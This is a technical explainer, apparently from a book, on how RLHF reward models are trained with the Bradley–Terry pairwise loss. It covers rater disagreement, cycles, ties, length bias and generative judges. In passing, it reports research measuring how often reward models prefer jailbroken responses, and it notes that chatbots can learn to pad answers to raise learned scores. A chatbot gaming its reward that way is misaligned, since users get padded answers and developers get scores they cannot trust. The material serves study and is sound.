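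Most developers build the reward model from the SFT model, which already represents requests and answers well, but the starting point seems to matter less than this reason suggests. Ouyang and colleagues describe starting from the SFT model, but according to their appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. They got similar results starting from GPT-3 or the SFT model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a reward model for summaries predicted human preferences less accurately when it started from the SFT model than from the model before fine-tuning.

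### What one update does

The slope of the pairwise loss with respect to the score difference is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Since $\Delta=r_c-r_r$, the two scores have equal and opposite gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r}=1-\sigma(\Delta).$$

Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by the same amount. The size of the push, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, is the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred.

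| Score difference Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

If the scores were themselves parameters, one gradient step with a step size of 1 would put the preferred response in an equally scored pair 1 ahead and reduce the pair's loss from 0.693 to 0.313. If the preferred response had started 1 behind, it would end up 0.46 ahead. If it had started 4 ahead, its lead would hardly change.

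In practice, the update changes the network's parameters, through which both responses pass. For the head's weights, a step of size 1 adds

$$(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(h_c-h_r).$$

Suppose the hidden state had just three features: whether the response is about the sky, whether it names a physical mechanism, and whether it uses vague filler. In the earlier example, the response about Rayleigh scattering has the values (1, 1, 0) and the one about "the atmosphere and stuff" has (1, 0, 1). If their scores start equal, the weights change by (0, 0.5, −0.5). The weight for being about the sky stays the same because both responses have that feature. Real features are rarely this tidy. The update also changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two responses, whatever the rater's reason was, so if the better explanation is also longer, the weight on length rises too.

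The reward model scores both responses with the same weights, partly because separate networks for chosen and rejected responses could achieve a low loss without learning anything about quality. If one network output 10 for any text and the other output 0, the loss would be almost zero. A developer also wouldn't know which network to use on a new response, which isn't labeled as chosen or rejected.

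Sharing weights also means that an update can raise both scores, as long as it raises the chosen response's score more. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the scores of chosen responses fluctuated while the loss and accuracy remained stable.

The score difference is sometimes printed with the wrong sign. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives the loss as $\log(1+e^{r_c-r_r})$. This equals 1.313 when the chosen response scores 1 higher and 0.313 when the rejected response scores 1 higher, so minimising it would train the model to prefer what raters rejected. This is clearly a misprint, and Lambert's later textbook chapter has the terms in the right order.

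One way to check a formula for the loss is to see whether it gives a value close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Code can be checked by measuring how often the trained model scores the chosen response higher in pairs it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 30% where one would expect 70% suggests that the code has reversed the sign or swapped the chosen and rejected columns.

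### Scores have no fixed zero

Let $c(x)$ be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score. The new difference is

$$\big[r_\phi(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r_\phi(x,y_r)+c(x)\big]=r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)=\Delta.$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves every $\Delta$ unchanged, so the loss stays the same too. For example, a reward model that scores two answers about the sky at 1.2 and −0.3 fits the comparison as well as one that scores them at 101.2 and 99.7. The size of the gap between scores does matter, because it determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Doubling every score would turn a lead of 1 into a lead of 2 and raise that probability from 73% to 88%.

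The simplest case is a constant shared by all prompts, such as the head's $b$. It cancels in every pair, so it gets no gradient, and the rest of the network can also shift all the scores together. Huang and colleagues trained each of their models four times with different random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average score, which depends on where zero falls, had a standard deviation of 2.4 across the four runs, while accuracy at ranking responses varied by only 0.3 percentage points around 67%.

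Ouyang and colleagues removed this arbitrary constant before reinforcement learning by setting the head's bias so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0. For example, if the demonstrations had averaged 2.3, every score would have dropped by 2.3, and a response at 2.8 would have moved to 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues had already done the same with the human-written reference summaries. According to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), this makes it slightly easier to compare rewards between runs and, if it affects the later optimisation at all, probably helps it. Christiano and colleagues fixed the zero point too, and also rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation.

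Subtracting one number from every score can't remove an offset that differs between prompts. The following scores would be possible after InstructGPT's normalisation:

| Prompt | Demonstration | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Write a poem about rain. | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

The demonstrations average 0, as required. The better response in each pair leads by 1.5 points, but the worse answer about the sky scores 2.5 points more than the better poem. A developer who kept only responses with positive scores would keep both answers about the sky and discard both poems. The offsets between prompts are unlikely to be completely random, because all prompts share one network, but the loss does not make them meaningful.

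To compare scores across prompts, a developer needs a further convention. The developer could subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which would put the better response in each row at 1.0 and the worse one at −0.5. The developer could also collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, because then the offsets no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons can also make training more effective, though a rater may find it odd to judge whether a poem is better than an explanation.

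### Rankings of up to nine responses

Each InstructGPT ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, from 6 when $K$ is four to 36 when it is nine. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

When nine responses are ranked, each one appears in eight of the 36 pairs. If the pairs are shuffled, a response can contribute to eight separate updates in one pass, much as if the model had trained on it for eight epochs. Some results also follow from others. If the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. The 36 pairs therefore carry less information than 36 independent yes-or-no results would. There are 9!, or about 363,000, possible rankings of nine responses, which amounts to 18.5 bits of information rather than 36.

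Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, with the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

where the sum covers every pair in the ranking and $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$. The model scores each response once, the code computes all the differences from those scores, and the whole ranking contributes to one update. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model then no longer overfitted in its single pass, and that its accuracy and loss on validation data were much better. The idea of averaging over all the pairs was not new, since *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had used such a loss for several summaries of the same document.

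When four responses have equal scores, each of the six pairs pushes with a strength of 0.5, and the formula divides the total by 6. The best response wins three pairs, so its push is $3\times0.5/6=0.25$ upwards. The second wins two and loses one, for a net push of about 0.08 upwards. The third gets a net push of about 0.08 downwards, and the fourth gets 0.25 downwards. A single update therefore spreads the scores in the order of the ranking.

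Grouping also saves a lot of computation. Nine responses require nine forward passes, one per response. Processing the 36 pairs separately would require 72 passes, most of them repeats. InstructGPT's batches held 64 prompts, so they could include up to 2,304 comparisons.

The grouped loss also weights the data differently. It divides by the number of pairs for each prompt, so every prompt has the same total weight, and a pair from a ranking of four responses counts six times as much as a pair from a ranking of nine. In a shuffled dataset, every pair counts equally, so a prompt with nine responses gets six times the weight of a prompt with four. This is similar to the choice between averaging the SFT loss per response and per token.

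### Why training usually stops after one epoch

Ouyang and colleagues found that even with grouped rankings, the reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch. Part of the reason is the loss itself. Suppose a network ranks every training pair correctly, so that every $\Delta$ is positive. Multiplying all its scores by 2 doubles every $\Delta$ and lowers every loss, and multiplying by 10 lowers the losses further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no best set of scores and training keeps pushing them apart. The network can increase the gaps just by enlarging the weights in its head.

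If raters judged each pair many times, their disagreements would stop this growth. With a 75:25 split, for example, the loss is lowest at a lead of 1.10. But most pairs have a single label, which has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous vote, and a large network can memorise many such labels. The next table shows what happens when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. It assumes that the model gives its preferred response the same lead in every pair, and chooses correctly for all training pairs but only 73% of new ones. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so much higher accuracy on new pairs would be hard to reach.

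| Lead in every pair | Loss on training pairs | Average loss on new pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.583 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.667 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.357 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.700 | 73% |

A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693. At a lead of 5, the confident model has a higher loss than that, even though it still picks the right response as often as before. The gradient from correctly ranked pairs shrinks as the lead grows, which slows the lead's growth but doesn't reverse it. In practice, overfitting can also lower accuracy if the network memorises accidental features of particular responses.

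InstructGPT's SFT model, by contrast, kept improving over 16 epochs. The next stage of training uses the reward model's scores, so exaggerated differences between them do direct harm, whereas the chatbot's probabilities matter only through the text it writes. A preference pair also gives the network much less to learn from, because two 100-token responses share one label, while a 100-token demonstration has 100 targets.

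Christiano and colleagues had far less data and used other protections. They penalised large parameters, adjusting the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, and averaged the predictions of several reward models. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$. This keeps the loss on any pair below 3.0, so one careless answer can't dominate an update. It also keeps the loss above 0.05. A larger lead for the preferred option still lowers the loss slightly, so the assumption weakens the pressure towards extreme scores but doesn't remove it.

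According to Lambert, the most common practice for language models is to train the reward model for a single epoch, which helps prevent overfitting. Huang and colleagues and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* both did this. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* also often trained several reward models from different random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* instead trained its reward models for two to three epochs, until the loss and accuracy on the training data levelled off. Training curves can't reveal overfitting, so a developer who trains for longer than one epoch should watch the loss on held-out pairs.

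## What does the reward model learn when preferences conflict, tie or differ in strength?

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and comparisons are plentiful, the difference $\Delta$ between two responses' scores approaches the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for networks that score a fixed numerical representation of the text. The estimates are least reliable when raters almost always prefer the same response, because a small error in a probability $p$ produces an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the log-odds. An error of one percentage point shifts $\Delta$ by 0.04 near 50%, but by about 0.5 near 98%.

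This guarantee assumes that each response has one true value and that raters differ only by random error. But raters may want different things, see no difference between two responses, or feel strongly about one pair and hardly care about another. Training still produces a score for every response, and a somewhat higher loss may be the only sign that the assumption is false.

### When raters disagree

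When two of InstructGPT's contractors judged the same pair of responses, they chose the same one 72.6% of the time. To test whether the reward model would also predict new people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 72.4% of the choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those by contractors in the held-out group. Most of what the models learned therefore also applied to new people, at least those whom OpenAI had hired and instructed in the same way.

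An agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with different limits on a reward model's accuracy. If raters split 84:16 on every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree just as often, but no model could exceed 73%. Without several labels for each pair, a developer can't tell how close a reward model is to its limit.

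Random slips by raters average out over many comparisons, but lasting differences in what raters want do not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They worked out what the pairwise loss does with it when comparisons are unlimited, every pair of responses is equally common and each response can take any score. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores) means that for every response $a$

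$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b}P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ when it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the actual expected number. Since the left side rises with $r(a)$, responses with a higher average win rate get higher scores. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

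This rule can score one response above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Probability from the fitted scores |
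|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B may well be the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But B's lead over A depends on how often C appears. A would have the highest score if the two pairs that include C each appeared less than half as often as the pair of A and B. A developer can reverse the ranking of two responses by changing which other responses raters see, even if no rater's preferences change.

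Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, their favourite, A, would come first, winning 60% of its comparisons to C's 50% and B's 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value each when a response includes this information, and the other 20% gain 20 points each. Including it adds 3.2 points on average, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them low. Siththaranjan and colleagues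 proved that when comparisons depend on hidden context, such as the user's income here, no method can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data. The pairwise loss does recover that order if the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every response independently.

**Scores with a spread.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the loss is

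$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2+s_r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the chosen response's mean is 1 higher, the predicted probability that it wins is 92% when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The model can thus represent a response that people disagree about. A second version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced values.

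They tested both versions on Anthropic's public preference dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful response for half the labels and the more harmless one for the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include which rule a rater followed. The table shows how often each model scored a response that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, higher than a safe response.

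| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

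The distributions alone made the models slightly more likely to rate jailbroken responses higher. The improvement came from the cautious versions, which rank each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response scores low if it is very helpful by one standard but harmful by the other. The same caution would count against any answer on which people reasonably disagree. A developer who knows which rule produced each label could train two separate models, so this method is most useful when nobody recorded the difference. It can also help detect such a difference. In the version that uses normal distributions, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

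### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. This can happen even if every rater is consistent, for example when three groups of equal size rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal, every predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. A model that could predict the two-thirds probability for each pair would have a loss of 0.637.

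The Bradley–Terry model excludes cycles because it assumes a single underlying ranking that determines which item is more likely to win. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) proposes a family of statistical models without this assumption and reports better results than Bradley–Terry on simulated and real data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, adapt the idea to language models. Their general preference model gives each response a list of coordinates, which in the simplest case describes an arrow in a plane. For responses $i$ and $j$ with arrows $v_i$ and $v_j$, the log-odds that $i$ wins are

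$$s(i,j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

For arrows of length 1, this is the sine of the angle from $i$'s arrow to $j$'s. If the arrows for A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Multiplying the formula by 0.8 would make that probability two thirds. The model learns such a multiplier for each prompt. If all the arrows have the same second coordinate, the formula reduces to a difference in scores, as in Bradley–Terry.

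A network can also represent cycles if it takes both responses as input together and predicts the winner. But comparing every pair among nine responses then takes 36 passes through the network, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. The general preference model needs only nine passes, and swapping the responses always reverses the sign of $s$.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences. In one, honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The Bradley–Terry model could not have scored above 67%, because it ranks the responses in a strict order, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. Since the cycles were constructed, the test doesn't show how common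 they are among real raters.

The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With the best of several embedding sizes, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, so this gain probably comes more from the scoring layer's greater flexibility than from the model's ability to represent cyclic preferences.

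The results for chatbots were less convincing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with both kinds of reward model and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0 at 12 stages of training. The chatbots trained with the general preference model had a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but in ten of them they had a lower length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers. In one of the final comparisons, their answers were 65% longer than the other chatbot's.

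*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same model. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) argues that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some pattern of preferences the model can't represent. In a single plane, for example, if A, B and C form a cycle, their arrows spread around the whole circle. No fourth response can then beat all three, because their arrows would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead of its own.

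### Strength, ties and rankings

The standard pairwise loss treats a slight preference the same as a strong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters agree more often when the preference is stronger, but most pairs have only one label, so the reward model has to estimate strength from similar pairs.

Meta asked its raters for this information directly when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. They chose a response and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta's loss subtracts a margin $m$ that depends on this answer:

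$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

On one scale Meta tried, $m$ ranged from 3 for a significantly better response to 0 for a negligibly better one. At a score difference of 1, the standard loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27. A margin of 3 raises this to 0.88, so training keeps widening the gap between clearly unequal responses. Meta reported better accuracy on helpfulness, especially where the responses differed clearly, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit diminished as the dataset grew. With a margin, $\Delta$ also no longer estimates the log-odds of preference.

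Developers often discard pairs of responses that raters consider equally good, although a tie is evidence that the two scores should be close. A simple way to use this evidence is to count a tie as half a win for each response. The loss is then $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores, and it is lowest when the scores are equal.

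The statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a fuller model in 1967. They assumed that a judge declares a tie unless the difference seems larger than some threshold $\eta$, so that

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\eta),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(\Delta-\eta)-\sigma(-\Delta-\eta).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, two responses tie 24% of the time if their scores are equal and 11% of the time if their scores differ by 2. The loss for a win is the same as Meta's with a constant margin, but here the margin is the threshold for a tie, and the model can learn it from the share of ties.

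**Ordinal ratings.** A reward model can also learn what a score means in absolute terms, which comparisons alone can't teach it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, using the language model's own output probabilities. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's:

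$$P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\sum_{k}p_c(k)\sum_{j<k}p_r(j).$$

Equal ratings count as a failure here, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues count them as half a win in the similar version of their model. If each response is equally likely to be rated 5 or 6, the predicted probability that a given one wins is 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Training under the stricter rule pushes the model further towards separating the two responses.

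For some pairs, annotators also label each response as good, normal or bad, and a modified loss trains the reward model to concentrate its probability on the part of the rating scale that matches the label. A developer could then discard every response below a certain rating, which isn't possible with Bradley–Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. The labels had little effect on accuracy, changing the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points across four model sizes.

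Without the quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averaged 74.2%, compared with 68.6% for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. The two started from different language models, so the difference may not come from the loss. The Bradley–Terry model scored higher on both parts of the PPE benchmark, by 4.4 points on preferences and 0.6 on correctness.

**Whole rankings.** When raters rank several responses, the Plackett–Luce model gives a probability for the entire ranking. It assumes that the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For responses numbered from best to worst, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$,

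$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the factors are 0.665 and 0.731, so the probability is 0.486 and the loss is 0.72. With two responses, this loss is the standard pairwise loss.

Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of nine responses as one observation, while the pairwise loss treats it as 36 separate comparisons. If all nine scores are equal, the Plackett–Luce loss is 12.8, the natural logarithm of the number of possible rankings, while the 36 pairwise losses add up to 25. InstructGPT's developers instead avoided much of this overcounting by averaging the loss over the pairs in each ranking.

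Plackett–Luce doesn't resolve disagreements between raters. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Fitted to these rankings, Plackett–Luce also gives B the highest score. It predicts that 53% of raters would put B first, 32% A and 15% C, but 40% actually put B first, 60% A and none C.

### Length, style and other misleading cues

Minimising the pairwise loss trains a reward model to use any feature that helps predict which response won, whether or not it influenced the rater. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A model that scores responses only by length, giving the longer one a lead of 0.41, has a loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives both responses the same score. If the share is 70% and the lead rises to 0.85, the loss falls to 0.611. Headings, lists and a confident tone can lower the loss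 in the same way.

Such cues are often partly legitimate. A longer explanation may have won because it included a necessary step, and the reward model can't easily separate the step from the extra words if the two usually occur together. It may then give a high score to an answer padded with repetition. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the chatbot can learn to produce the padding.

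One correction, called ODIN, trains separate scores for length and quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested it with prompts from a different dataset than the reward model was trained on. They measured response quality with a larger "gold" reward model, which stands in for human judgement. Quality rose modestly when they used ODIN's score to pick the best of several responses, but fell when they used it to train a chatbot. They conclude that correcting for length alone is not enough. A simple length penalty during reinforcement learning, as in *Rufus-Air*, can discourage detail that a user needs.

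Zhang, Liu and colleagues' own remedy is to give the model more information about why a response is good. Some datasets include separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Their reward model has one output for the overall preference and one for each attribute, all computed from the same hidden state $h$. It minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(w\cdot(h_c-h_r)\big)+\lVert W h_m-a\rVert^2,$$

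where $w$ and $W$ are the weights of the two sets of outputs, $h_m$ is the hidden state for a response with attribute ratings, and $a$ is the list of those ratings. The first term is the standard pairwise loss. The second is the squared error in predicting the ratings, and minimising it forces the network to represent qualities that the pairwise labels lump together. The two terms can use different responses, which matters because attribute ratings are much scarcer than preferences.

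This joint model led to better responses, as scored by the gold model, than the standard reward model, ODIN and another recent method did, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 405 responses. The preference output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs, seemingly because joint training had already improved the representation they share. Sharing the network also mattered. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained separate preference and attribute models and averaged their scores, picking the best of several responses worked worse than with the standard model alone, because the attribute model had too little data.

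The chatbot and reward models in these comparisons had only 2 billion parameters each, and the gold model may share some of their biases. An independent test in which people judge padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would give stronger evidence that the method removes misleading cues.

### Is the right order enough?

Most of these methods are meant to improve the probabilities or the meaning of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that neither is necessary for choosing the best of several responses. If better responses always score higher, the highest-scoring response is the best one, whatever the gaps between the scores. They call this property order consistency and show that a plain classifier can provide it.

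The classifier sees each response separately, with the label "won" or "lost", and its logit serves as the score. For one preference pair, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y_r))\big).$$

The scores no longer appear as a difference, so adding a constant to all of them changes the loss. A developer can also use standard classification software, including decision-tree methods, even if that software doesn't support the pairwise loss.

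The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a random opponent. In the earlier example with three responses, it would give B, A and C logits of 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39, matching their win rates of 70%, 60% and 20%. The pairwise loss gives the same order because every response faces the same opponents equally often. The classifier is at a disadvantage when opponents differ in quality, because an excellent response that lost to an even better one gets only the label "lost", while the Bradley–Terry loss takes the opponent's score into account.

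Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Existing reward models supplied the labels, with simulated errors. For each test prompt, each trained model picked the best of 500 responses, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored that pick. The classifiers generally did better, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also lost less performance as the share of wrong labels rose.

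The classifiers' advantage with noisy labels is surprising, because the simulated errors followed the same logistic formula that Bradley–Terry assumes. Small networks may overfit more easily with one loss than with the other. The simulation also leaves out real raters' errors that depend on length, style and personal taste. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only 73% of the time, so an error rate below 10% would be hard to achieve for ordinary chat, and the classifier therefore seems worth testing on human labels.

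The same experiments compared ways to choose pairs. When two responses to a prompt are similar in quality, raters often pick the worse one. Under one set of assumptions, Sun and colleagues calculated that only 67% of labels would be correct, rising to 84% if the variance in quality were ten times larger. Comparing responses to different prompts increases the typical gap in quality, and it produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But it's unclear how far this result applies to human raters, because the labels came from reward models. If those models were trained only on comparisons within prompts, their scores would contain arbitrary offsets between prompts.

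Only the order of the scores matters when choosing the best response from a list, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weighs the gain in score against the distance from the reference model. The size of the gaps between scores then affects the result, so two reward models that rank responses in the same order can produce different chatbots.

### Reward models that write a judgement first

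Developers often use reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they grade. Developers show the model both responses and reward it when it picks the one the rater preferred. In another version, the model scores each response separately, and developers reward it when the rater's preferred response gets the higher score.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this right-or-wrong reward discards useful information, because a model that narrowly misjudges a pair gets the same reward as one that is completely wrong. Their method, BTPO, keeps the Bradley–Terry probability and adds the written judgement to it.

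The model reads one response and writes its thoughts about the quality. It then sees the question "Is this response good?", and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Different thoughts lead to different probabilities, so let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the averages over all the thoughts the model might write about the chosen and rejected responses. They take the place of the strengths in the original Bradley–Terry formula:

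$$P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and its gradient is

$$-\frac{p_r}{p_c+p_r}\big(\nabla\log p_c-\nabla\log p_r\big).$$

The fraction at the front is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, which also scales the gradient in the standard loss.

The model can't average over every possible thought, so BTPO samples four for each response. Suppose the thoughts about the chosen response lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and those about the rejected response average 0.25. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 67%, and the factor is 0.33. Each thought about the chosen response is weighted by its share of the total, giving weights of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The update makes the thoughts with larger weights more probable relative to the others. For the rejected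 response, it makes the thoughts that led to a favourable verdict relatively less probable.

Feng and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often the models predicted the preferred response. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
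| Bradley–Terry with thoughts written beforehand | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| BTPO without the factor | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

Adding thoughts from the untrained model made little difference, so the model had to learn what to write. The gain was clearest in maths, where checking the steps helps most. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain was only 1.3 points on 1,000 test pairs, which could be due to chance. Removing the factor made the model worse than the standard one on all three tests. Across the four models Feng and colleagues trained, BTPO beat the other methods by up to 4.8% on helpfulness and harmlessness and up to 9.1% in maths.

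The generative models trained with a right-or-wrong reward did worse overall than standard Bradley–Terry models. With Qwen2.5-7B, one that read both responses together scored 53.7% in maths, barely better than guessing, while BTPO scored 85.4%. Feng and colleagues gave these models no supervised fine-tuning on how to write a judgement, and formatting errors can lower their scores. But RM-R1, a published model that had received such training, reached only 55.0% in their tests.

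Other comparisons are closer. Among the DeepSeek models listed in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a generative reward model averaged 69.9% on the four benchmarks, and a Bradley–Terry model of the same size averaged 68.6%. The generative model led by 11 points on the RMB benchmark, while the Bradley–Terry model led by 7 on the correctness part of PPE. These models are much weaker than the ones developers now use as judges, so the results don't show which approach works better at the largest scale.

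Writing a judgement also takes far more computation than producing one number. BTPO allows up to 1,000 tokens of thought for each response, and reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of responses. For everyday chat, where Feng and colleagues found smaller gains than in maths, the standard reward model may still be the better use of the same computation. The extra computation is easier to justify when a judge can find an error only by working through the answer.

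## What happens when the chatbot is trained to raise the learned score?

Reinforcement learning starts from the model trained with the SFT loss and trains it to write responses that get a high score $r$ from the reward model, which was trained with the pairwise loss. The starting model also serves as the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and training keeps the chatbot's responses from departing too far from what the reference model would write.

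### The objective and its optimum

Training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's responses. The second is the penalty for departing from the reference model, with its strength set by the KL coefficient $\beta$. Without the penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward model, because a chatbot asked for a story would write the same one every time it got the same prompt.

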